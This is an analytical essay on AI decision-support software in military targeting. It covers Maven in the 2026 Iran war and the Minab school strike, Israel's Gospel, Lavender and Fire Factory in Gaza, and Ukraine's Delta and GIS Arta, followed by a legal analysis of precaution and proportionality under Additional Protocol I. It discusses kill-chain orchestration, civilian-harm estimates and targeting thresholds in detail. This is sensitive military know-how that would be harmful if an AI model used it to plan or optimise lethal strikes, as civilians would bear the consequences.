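The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now covers most of a kill chain, which makes it orchestration software as well as a source of targets. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action that include the munitions (reported in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A commander can go from target to strike in a single program.

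Accounts differ on what language models add. According to Klare, Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and commanders can use the two together to list items such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. Elon Musk's Grok was also part of Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to a US government court brief cited in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

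The best-known evidence on staffing comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, the corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With 20 people, each would have to make a decision every 72 seconds. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and it measures only output, so it gives little idea of how many bad targets 20 people would catch.

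In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding and spread it across the armed forces. Hudson points out in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus that the military was still investigating the strike on a school in Minab at the time.

### The first day of the Iran war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

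The number of these targets that the software proposed is uncertain. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from nominating a target to displaying it on a map. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets hit, but no published record shows whether they were the same targets.

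In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official gave Lowell the clearest account of the process. Specialist analysts designate a building as a possible target, often years in advance and under several layers of oversight. The entry then stays in a database and may go unexamined until someone considers a strike. When war approaches, planners draw lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with AI tools, and can reorder them by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction. The list for the opening phase contained thousands of entries, and it remains unclear whether anyone verified each one first.

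On this account, people judged which buildings were military, and software helped decide which of those old judgements to act on and in what order. If so, the first day's pace doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because they could have checked many of the fixed sites weeks earlier. At half an hour each, checking 3,000 entries would take 1,500 hours, or a week's work for about 38 analysts.

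Cooper said publicly that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav. Nothing published contradicts this, but his assurance covers only the last decision in the process.

### The Minab school

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

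The school shared a block with a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the yard. Yuan (2026) reports these details for China's Xinhua news agency in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, citing CNN.

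People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The missile was an American Tomahawk. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting separately told the Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list.

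Later reports describe two chances to catch the error. The first came in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged the changes in a tool that was not linked to the main target database, so the planners never saw the note.

The second came just before the war. CNN's sources said that the military's two target databases displayed warnings that entries on Iran needed updating before use. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". In Yuan's summary, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, were not updated, and some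 contained intelligence that was ten years old.

That order of work is defensible if the aim is to protect one's own troops on the first day, but it left the staff with their least reliable information about the sites that could most easily have waited. Commanders could have postponed strikes on every fixed target with an old entry and lost little.

### Did the software cause the error?

Albergotti's sources blame people. The base was a deliberate target, which analysts had selected in advance and put on a list that Central Command has built over decades under lawyers' scrutiny. Human reviewers would normally have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have requested a computer analysis that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but without an older image beside the new one, they had little reason to suspect anything. Albergotti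 argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search would have found the school.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, also does not blame the technology. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

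In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of that reporting, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information in a target's file. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

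Both sides may be right. Maven could have worked exactly as Palantir designed it while officers relied on a check that it didn't perform, which would be an error of omission. The denial is slightly at odds with the company's earlier publicity. In March its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called the campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). But software can speed up a campaign without causing a particular mistake in it.

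In one press account commanders ignored a warning, and in the other staff trusted the absence of one. Both accounts can be true if the databases carried a general notice that entries needed updating but did not mark this site as changed. Officers can easily override a notice that applies to thousands of entries, because it doesn't identify which of them is a school.

Claude's role in the strike is unknown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes from the available analyses that Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but the same article says Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had ended up on an AI-generated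 list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti instead describes a list that people compiled over decades. Both descriptions of the list would be partly true if planners used AI to draw the day's targets from an old database compiled by people.

### Has the Pentagon released its findings?

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, nine months after the strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor given a final account, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The main facts about Minab therefore depend on anonymous officials. The American origin of the missile and the outdated data are the best supported, because several news organisations heard about them from different people. The claim of over-reliance on AI has much weaker support, since it seems to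 come from a single press report in September.

Cohen's account explains some of the delay. The military assesses damage in stages. The first two were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility. The third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A general from outside Central Command submitted an investigative report in April, and Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and attributed the delay to failures going back years that needed further examination. Cohen's other sources said that both reviews could have run at once and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". President Trump told Fox News he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

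The delay matters for evaluating the software as well as for the victims' families. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command locked down its interviews about Minab, so officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

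An earlier case had shown how little outsiders can find out. In February 2024, a Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented the death of a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in a strike that day and asked the military whether AI had caused the error. The military replied by pointing to an internal investigation.

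### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel. On its website in November 2023, it described automatic tools that produce targets quickly and pass a recommendation to an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. Complete agreement wouldn't show whether the analyst was still checking the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview earlier that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

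The Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender rates people. Almost everything known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which draws on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using clues such as frequent changes of phone. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

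Someone had to choose the cut-off score above which a person counted as a suspected militant, and officers said that lowering it produced more targets. The cut-off was a command decision expressed as a number, like the weight on civilian harm in the launcher example.

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone. If the error rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 would be wrong. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

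People then set how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill, reportedly 15 or 20 at some points in the war, and chose cheap unguided bombs for many such targets. Another program, known as "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man had gone home. For many strikes, software also estimated how many people were in the house by reducing the number of prewar residents in proportion to how many people had left the neighbourhood. If 12 people had lived in a house and half the neighbourhood had left, the estimate would be six. But families usually leave or stay together, so the true number was more likely to be zero or 12.

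The army rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

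The disagreement is partly about words, because a database that ranks people by their links to known militants could fit both descriptions. The denial of any predictive system is harder to accept. In a public lecture in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. He added that people made the decisions.

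Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute about review. The army hasn't released its review times, its error rates, the cut-off scores or the share of strikes that began with Lavender. Abraham's account is credible because his sources agree on many details and describe their own work, but he published no logs, screenshots or results from the sample with it. It is unknown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, how often officers rejected a name, or how long the practice lasted. Reviews of twenty seconds may have been typical or the worst case. A written rule that analysts must check independently doesn't refute the officers, who were describing how people applied the rules under pressure.

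### Delta and artillery software in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta began as a shared digital map. Drones, satellites, ground sensors and observers feed it, and units across the front can see the same enemy positions and stream the same video. An AI tool called Avengers searches that video for vehicles. The defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or some 1,700 a day. The same tank may be detected many times, and equipment becomes a target only when somebody decides to attack it, so the daily figure is not directly comparable with the smaller number of targets struck on the first day in Iran.

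GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers wrote for artillery, pairs targets with weapons. An observer enters a target's position, and the software works out which guns, mortars or drones are in range and offers the target to a suitable one. Its users told the Times in 2022 that this cut the time from sighting to firing from about 20 minutes to one. An observer has still seen the target, a commander can refuse it, and a crew fires the gun. Most of the 19 minutes saved came from replacing radio calls and hand calculations, so the gain didn't depend on anyone spending less time looking at the target.

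Humans play an even larger role with small attack drones. A pilot usually steers by camera and watches the target until impact or until jamming cuts the video feed. Some drones now use on-board autonomy to fly the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen a target and locked on to it.

Crews can make every engagement decision themselves and still be influenced by point values that someone else sets. Ukraine gives drone units points for video-confirmed hits, which the units exchange for new equipment. In spring 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a dead soldier 6. The government later raised the figure for a soldier to 12, which halved the value of a tank relative to a soldier and gave pilots more reason to target infantry instead of vehicles, without any officer having to order it.

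The human role is better documented in Ukraine than in the other two wars. Pilots' videos show people choosing targets, and visiting researchers and reporters in command posts describe the same. The performance figures are less reliable, because they come mainly from the ministry and the developers, who want support and customers, and because units publish hits far more often than misses. Ukraine has not published how often its software offered a wrong target or sent a shell towards its own troops. People remain in charge partly because recognition software still fails in smoke, under trees and against decoys, so their role may shrink if the software improves.

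### Finding targets and allocating strikes

Target generation means identifying what a force might attack, and strike allocation means choosing which of those targets to hit, with what and when. Software does both in all three armed forces, but the public evidence on each is very different.

| | Target generation | Strike allocation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Press accounts of how an old entry led to Minab | Officials describe Maven's tools, with no public record of a particular strike |
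| Israel | Army statements on the Gospel and anonymous officers on Lavender | A Bloomberg report from before the war |
| Ukraine | Ministry figures for detections | Users' and developers' accounts of time saved |

The July 2023 Bloomberg report describes an Israeli system called Fire Factory. The system calculates munition loads for targets the army has already approved, assigns thousands of those targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule for human operators to approve. It is the Israeli system closest to the orchestration software in the launcher example, but it has received far less attention than Lavender. How the army used it in Gaza is not public.

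The imbalance exists partly because mistakes in target generation leave visible evidence. Reporters can compare satellite images of a school with the claim that it was a naval base. They have no similar comparison to make when software hides the option of a smaller bomb that would have killed fewer people, because the target is still a real launcher, the strike looks like a success, and the records list the dead as expected collateral damage.

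The figures from Gaza and Minab are a poor guide to allocation. Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate measures mistakes in identifying people, so it can't be applied to software that chooses between a missile and a bomb. Minab shows that an old record can pass through a modern system and several layers of people, but it doesn't show whether Maven's ranking favoured speed over civilian safety. Ukraine comes closest to testing allocation in combat, but the targets are mostly military vehicles and troops near a front line that many civilians have left, so a tool that works well there could do badly in a city.

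The cases also give some reason to worry about allocation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that because machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily have outsized effects. His point applies at least as strongly to a weight in a ranking formula. Measuring the weight's effect would require a log of the options the software considered and removed, and none of the three governments has published such a log for any strike.

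## Can precaution and proportionality be met when software composes an attack?

Precaution and proportionality can be met as long as people check the attack that takes place, not an earlier version of it. The law of war doesn't forbid commanders from using software to match weapons to targets, but they must verify the target, choose weapons that spare civilians as far as feasible, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Orchestration software makes these duties harder to meet mainly because it can change the weapon, timing or target after somebody has checked them. It can also help by finding a safer option that a staff would have missed.

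### Five duties in Additional Protocol I

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 contain five duties that matter here:

- Verify the target. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.
- Choose means and methods with care. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
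- Refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Cancel or suspend. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
- Choose the least harmful target. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must select the one that they expect to endanger civilians least.

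An attack can satisfy one of these duties and breach another. In the launcher example, the missile was expected to cause 3 civilian casualties and the bomb 0.5. Even if 3 casualties wouldn't be excessive for destroying a launcher, firing the missile could still be unlawful if the bomb was a practicable alternative. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* likewise argues that commanders must take precautions even when an attack would be proportionate.

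A feasible precaution is usually one that is practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of civilians that software wrongly labels as targets. Per 1,000 nominations, it would prevent 100 errors if 200 were wrong, but only 5 if 10 were wrong. The law might require the delay in the first case but not in the second, so a force that has never measured its software's error rate can't tell which precautions it must take.

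### Which duties bind the United States?

The United States signed Protocol I but never ratified it, so customary law binds American forces, meaning the rules states follow because they regard them as law. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that states outside the treaty may need to look to custom for the applicable rules. The ban on disproportionate attacks is customary, and the United States has long supported taking all practicable precautions to minimise civilian harm.

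The Department of Defense sets out its interpretation of the law of war in the DoD Law of War Manual. The July 2023 update describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and adds a section on verifying targets. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) calls the changes significant but finds that they create confusion about how to apply them.

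The 2015 edition already listed adjusting the timing of an attack and selecting a less dangerous weapon as possible precautions. Just Security's *DOD's Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians* objected that the Pentagon seemed willing to drop a precaution if it carried any risk of a military disadvantage. A commander who learns that an attack would be disproportionate can't lawfully continue it, whether or not customary law contains a separate duty to cancel.

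The United States has disputed the duty to choose the least harmful target. A Just Security critique of the Pentagon's 2015 Manual gives the example of two roads whose destruction would bring the same military advantage. Destroying Road A would kill ten civilians, and destroying Road B would kill none. The critique argued that the Manual, as it then stood, allowed attackers to choose Road A. The Pentagon later amended the Manual, but Just Security still found several additions on distinction and proportionality mistaken or sharply contested. The dispute matters more in practice with a kill web, because software can compare both roads in seconds.

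There is also disagreement over which harms count. The Manual covers "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack" and excludes remote ones. Its examples include patients who die soon after an attack on a power station cuts off their hospital's electricity. An estimate that counts only people within range of the blast therefore does not meet even the Pentagon's narrower test.

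### Who plans or decides upon an attack?

During the negotiations over Protocol I and afterwards, Switzerland and Austria declared that junior commanders shouldn't bear the full duty of precaution. Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. A very large majority of delegations wanted the rule to cover junior officers too, according to Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, an account of a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec. A speaker at a Sanremo round table also rejected a limit by rank, on the view that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical capability to take the precautions (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

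Several people in the launcher brigade would meet that test. The commander who approves the strike decides upon it. An operations officer who sets the day's deadline and the cap on expected harm helps plan every attack those settings affect. The engineer who chose a default scoring weight months earlier is a harder case, because the engineer had no authority over any particular attack.

An officer with 20 seconds to approve a plan has the authority to do so but little practical ability to assess it. The armed force still has its duty, because the rules bind the state as well as its commanders. Gisel's experts considered that a force remains responsible when it puts an inexperienced commander in a situation beyond their expertise. The same reasoning should apply to a force that gives a competent officer too little time.

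### What would a reasonable commander have known?

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under this "reasonable commander" standard, an officer who attacks the crane lorry by mistake breaks the law unless the mistake was reasonable.

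The experts in Quebec disagreed about how objective the standard is. One thought it inherently subjective, even for commanders who act honestly and rationally. Another replied that the law can't possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation. They agreed that the rule for armed forces prohibits "excessive" harm, while the statute of the International Criminal Court requires "clearly excessive" harm for a conviction. An attack can therefore break the law of war without being a crime the court could punish.

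Software changes what a commander could reasonably have known. In a kill web, a commander may be able to query another unit's database for an image or an analyst's note, which makes it harder to argue that the information wasn't available. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* observes that the meaning of "feasible" has evolved with new ways of gathering and combining data. If a brigade's software can compare today's image with last month's, a reasonable commander will probably have to make that comparison when time allows.

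The commander also needs to know how good the information is. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources and methods, the remaining uncertainty and other possible explanations. A commander who sees only a label such as "launcher, 95 per cent" can't tell whether three sensors agreed or three databases copied the same old report.

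### Old target data

Old data most directly threatens the duty to verify. Wolf argues that this duty covers the whole process, from deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets to locating a particular one. A failure at any point can undo careful work elsewhere. In Wolf's example, a staff establishes beyond doubt that a factory is a military objective, but pilots attack from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory.

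Small error rates also add up. If a nomination passes through four steps that are each right 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). Software that joins the steps may present the result as a single confirmed target, and an officer who sees only that result can't tell which step was weakest.

A brigade can reduce the problem by showing the date of every important source and blocking approval until someone has rechecked any entry over a certain age. Rechecking is usually feasible for a building, such as the school at Minab, but may not be for a launcher that is about to move.

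### A pairing that fixes the weapon

When software recommends a target and a weapon together, it combines two questions that the law treats separately. An officer may have good evidence that a launcher is real and approve the plan for that reason, without considering whether the recommended missile is the right way to destroy it. Directive 3000.09 addresses only who selected the target, but article 57 also requires care in choosing the weapon.

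Whether the missile is lawful depends partly on why the bomb is missing from the screen. If the aircraft has no fuel, the bomb isn't a feasible alternative. If the software removed it because of a ten-minute deadline that an analyst guessed, the guess has settled a legal question without anyone noticing. One remedy is to have the software always display the feasible option with the lowest expected harm, even if it ranks fortieth, along with what the commander would give up by choosing it. In this case, the bomb would take seven minutes longer and reduce the hit probability by a tenth.

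### An estimate for the wrong munition

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian harm from an attack. Analysts base it on the weapon's effects, the aim point, the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be there at the time. Staff therefore can't simply reuse an estimate if the munition or the way it is used changes.

Earlier, the software replaced the bomb with a heavier one, and the expected harm rose from 0.5 to 1.5. A modest increase in the weapon's size can cause such a rise, because the area in which people are at risk grows with the square of its radius. If the radius increases from 20 to 35 metres, the area increases from about 1,260 to about 3,850 square metres, which puts roughly three times as many people at risk if they are evenly spread.

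If the software substitutes a heavier bomb but leaves the first estimate on the screen, the commander approves the strike after seeing only a third of the expected harm. The commander may have acted reasonably on the information shown, but whoever allowed the substitution without a new estimate probably hasn't taken all feasible precautions. A computer can recalculate the estimate very quickly, so a military objection to requiring a new one would be hard to sustain.

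Even a fresh estimate can be incomplete. Standard models often omit secondary explosions, such as those from fuel or ammunition stored near the target. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross, draws attention to indirect and cumulative harm when attacks damage infrastructure on which civilians depend. Software that adds up blast casualties for 20 separate strikes may leave out the harm caused when two of them together cut off a city's water.

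### Reassignment after legal review

A legal adviser reviews a particular plan. Suppose the adviser clears a strike on a launcher in a lay-by at 10:30, when the road is usually empty. The software then sends that aircraft elsewhere and assigns another that can arrive at 11:15. The target, bomb and aim point are the same, but a school bus stops in the lay-by at 11:10, so the earlier legal advice no longer covers the attack.

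The duty to take precautions continues until the attack, and sometimes during it. Gisel's experts gave the example of a pilot who arrives to find more civilians than expected and must reassess the strike. They also noted that many pilots never see the target, because their bombs fly to coordinates entered beforehand. In a kill web, the person watching the lay-by may belong to a different unit from the one that fires. The duty to cancel has little practical effect unless that person can reach someone with the power to stop the attack.

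A force could cancel a plan's legal clearance whenever the weapon, aim point or time window changes, or the expected harm rises. If 200 of 1,000 plans changed after review and each changed plan took a legal adviser another three minutes, the extra work would total only ten person-hours. A small headquarters under fire might instead ask the adviser to clear a few substitutes in advance.

### Is a plan with ten strikes one attack or ten?

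Suppose a brigade wants to destroy ten launchers of equal military value, and its software proposes two plans. The staff has too few aircraft to combine the best parts of each.

| | Expected civilian harm | Total | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 3 in each of ten attacks | 30 | 3 |
| Plan Y | 1 in each of nine attacks, 15 in the tenth | 24 | 15 |

Software that minimises the total picks Y. The law sets no number at which harm becomes excessive. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept 3 expected casualties for one launcher but not 15. If each strike is a separate attack, the tenth strike in Y is unlawful, however few people the other nine endanger.

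A cap of 5 on each strike would make the software choose X, which raises the expected harm by 6. The brigade could instead carry out the first nine strikes in Y and leave the tenth launcher alone, for a total of 9 expected casualties, but software instructed to destroy all ten launchers would never propose this. Compared with that option, X destroys one more launcher and causes 21 more expected casualties. Every strike in X may be proportionate, but a commander who can do without the tenth launcher has good reason to prefer the nine strikes. The general duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians supports that choice.

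The answer changes if the ten strikes form a single attack. Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle where one attack ends and the next begins. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that the relevant military advantage is the one they expect from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. On that view, Y has 24 expected casualties for ten launchers, or 2.4 per launcher, and is better than X.

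The usual argument for judging proportionality over a whole attack, rather than strike by strike, relies on an example from 1944. The Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps around the Pas de Calais to make Germany expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Each raid achieved little on its own, and its main value lay in the deception. Some writers would count an entire military campaign as the whole, while others insist on a finite operation with defined limits. In *Galić*, prosecutors wanted the tribunal to judge each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so at least for the shelling of a crowd of about 200 at a football match.

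For the brigade, the better test is whether the strikes depend on one another. If a convoy can cross a valley safely only once all ten launchers are gone, it makes sense to assess the strikes together. If each launcher is a separate threat, planning the strikes in one batch doesn't make them one attack. Otherwise, a force could make a strike that is disproportionate on its own lawful by having the software plan it alongside nine others.

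The ICRC has argued that however a force groups its strikes, it must assess military advantage and expected civilian harm on the same scale. A commander who counts the advantage of striking ten launchers must also count all 24 expected casualties, and must still look for a safer way to carry out the tenth strike.

Plan X raises the opposite problem, since ten acceptable attacks can add up to a great deal of harm. In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might together be unlawful. A committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor called this a progressive statement of the law and said that an accumulation of lawful attacks isn't in itself a crime. The question will matter more as software lets forces carry out more attacks that are each acceptable on their own.

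### Can software compute proportionality?

Staffs already compute parts of it when they estimate civilian harm and the probability that a weapon will work. Prosecutors at the same tribunal argued in the *Gotovina* case that the value of a target should be weighed by the likelihood of destroying it. By that measure, the missile causes 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3, expected casualties for each launcher it is expected to destroy, and the bomb causes 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6. Those figures are useful, and an officer in a hurry might not work them out.

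The case for written weights also applies here, because people are inconsistent. Gisel's report mentions empirical research in which people with military expertise reacted radically differently to similar scenarios. Some lawyers go further and argue that article 57 requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine may one day do it as well or better.

The calculation does not show whether 3.3 casualties are too many for a launcher, which is the legal question. To answer it, somebody has to express the launcher's military value in civilian lives, and that value changes with the situation. A 2006 Israeli military manual acknowledged that there is "no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit.

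Averages can also hide differences that matter to a commander. A strike that is certain to kill three civilians has the same expected harm as one with a 1 per cent chance of killing 300. A commander might reasonably refuse the second because it could destroy a crowded shelter, or might first try to rule out that risk. If the software reports only the average of three deaths, the commander will not know to do either.

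Several recent works warn that numbers may replace judgement without anybody deciding they should. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces reliance on measurement in American targeting to the Vietnam War. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI replaces judgement with numbers in the least determinate parts of the law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection could gradually weaken as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment.

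American forces have some experience of this risk from using "non-combatant cut-off values", the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the figure was reportedly 30. The values were meant to set who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, but an officer could easily assume that a strike with 29 expected deaths was acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

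In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the ICRC holds that humans must make legal determinations, including whether civilian harm would be excessive, and can't transfer them to a computer program. They may use software to inform those decisions, but relying solely on one system's output to decide, for example, whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. Users need time to deliberate, the ability to understand and challenge the output, and another source to check it against.

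The last requirement is hard to meet in a kill web because two programs that draw on the same target database aren't independent sources, even if different companies wrote them. The ICRC's broader claim is persuasive because the treaty places the duties on "those who plan or decide", and the judgement about excess involves values that no sensor can supply. The claim leaves room for software to reject clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol recommends that the interests of civilians prevail when there is reason to hesitate, which would be a sensible default for such software.

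### Can software find a safer attack?

Supporters say that decision aids can make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law (Assaad and Dorsey, *Designing Lawful Military AI*, 2025). Their case is strongest for the choice of weapon. In the launcher example, 50 chains met the limits on range and protected sites, but a staff might consider only five. If it picked those five at random, it would have a one in ten chance of including the least harmful chain. A staff doesn't choose at random, but it may habitually favour weapons it knows over safer ones that belong to somebody else.

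The ICRC accepts that decision aids may help if forces design and use them properly, because commanders must assess the information available from all sources. A force that has such software may even have to use it, since a commander can hardly call a search for safer options impracticable if it takes eight seconds.

But the software will find safer attacks only if its designers have programmed it to look for them and given it a decent measure of harm. The Air Force's published DASH results cover speed, errors and viable plans, and include no figure for civilian harm. Orchestration software could plausibly make attacks safer, but no public evidence shows that it has done so in real ones.

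Identifying fighters involves a trade-off between missing some of them and selecting civilians, and better searching doesn't remove it. Wolf describes a hypothetical system that looks for people with several features typical of an armed group. If it requires a complete match, only 1 in 100 of the people it selects is a civilian, but it misses half of the fighters. If it accepted a 90 per cent match, it would find more fighters but also select more civilians. The commander who sets the threshold has to weigh these errors, and reviewers who look only at individual names may never learn what the threshold is.

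A faster force may also attack more often, even if each attack is safer. Suppose software cuts the expected civilian harm of an average strike from 2 to 1, and the force goes from 20 strikes a day to 80. Expected harm rises from 40 to 80 a day. Civilians are then in more danger overall, even though each strike may comply with the law better than before. Commanders and governments have to decide whether the extra attacks are worth it, and they can't settle that by showing that each strike is proportionate.

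### Does a decision aid need legal review under article 36?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A recommendation tool isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the argument for review rests mainly on the words "means or method". In a 2020 article cited by Wolf, Klaudia Klonowska argued for applying article 36 to AI decision aids.

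Wolf's own analysis supports reviewing this software under article 36. Wolf describes classifying people by indirect signs, such as frequent changes of phone, as a method of warfare. Using that method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the software wrongly selects an extremely high share of civilians and its human reviewers don't correct the errors. A force should want to discover this before it adopts the system, and the treaty provides the article 36 review for that purpose.

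The main objection is that such a rule would cover too much, as would a wider definition of autonomous weapons. A narrower rule could require review only of software that nominates targets, pairs them with weapons or estimates civilian harm. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* likewise urges regulators to consider the legal risks of decision aids as well as autonomous weapons.

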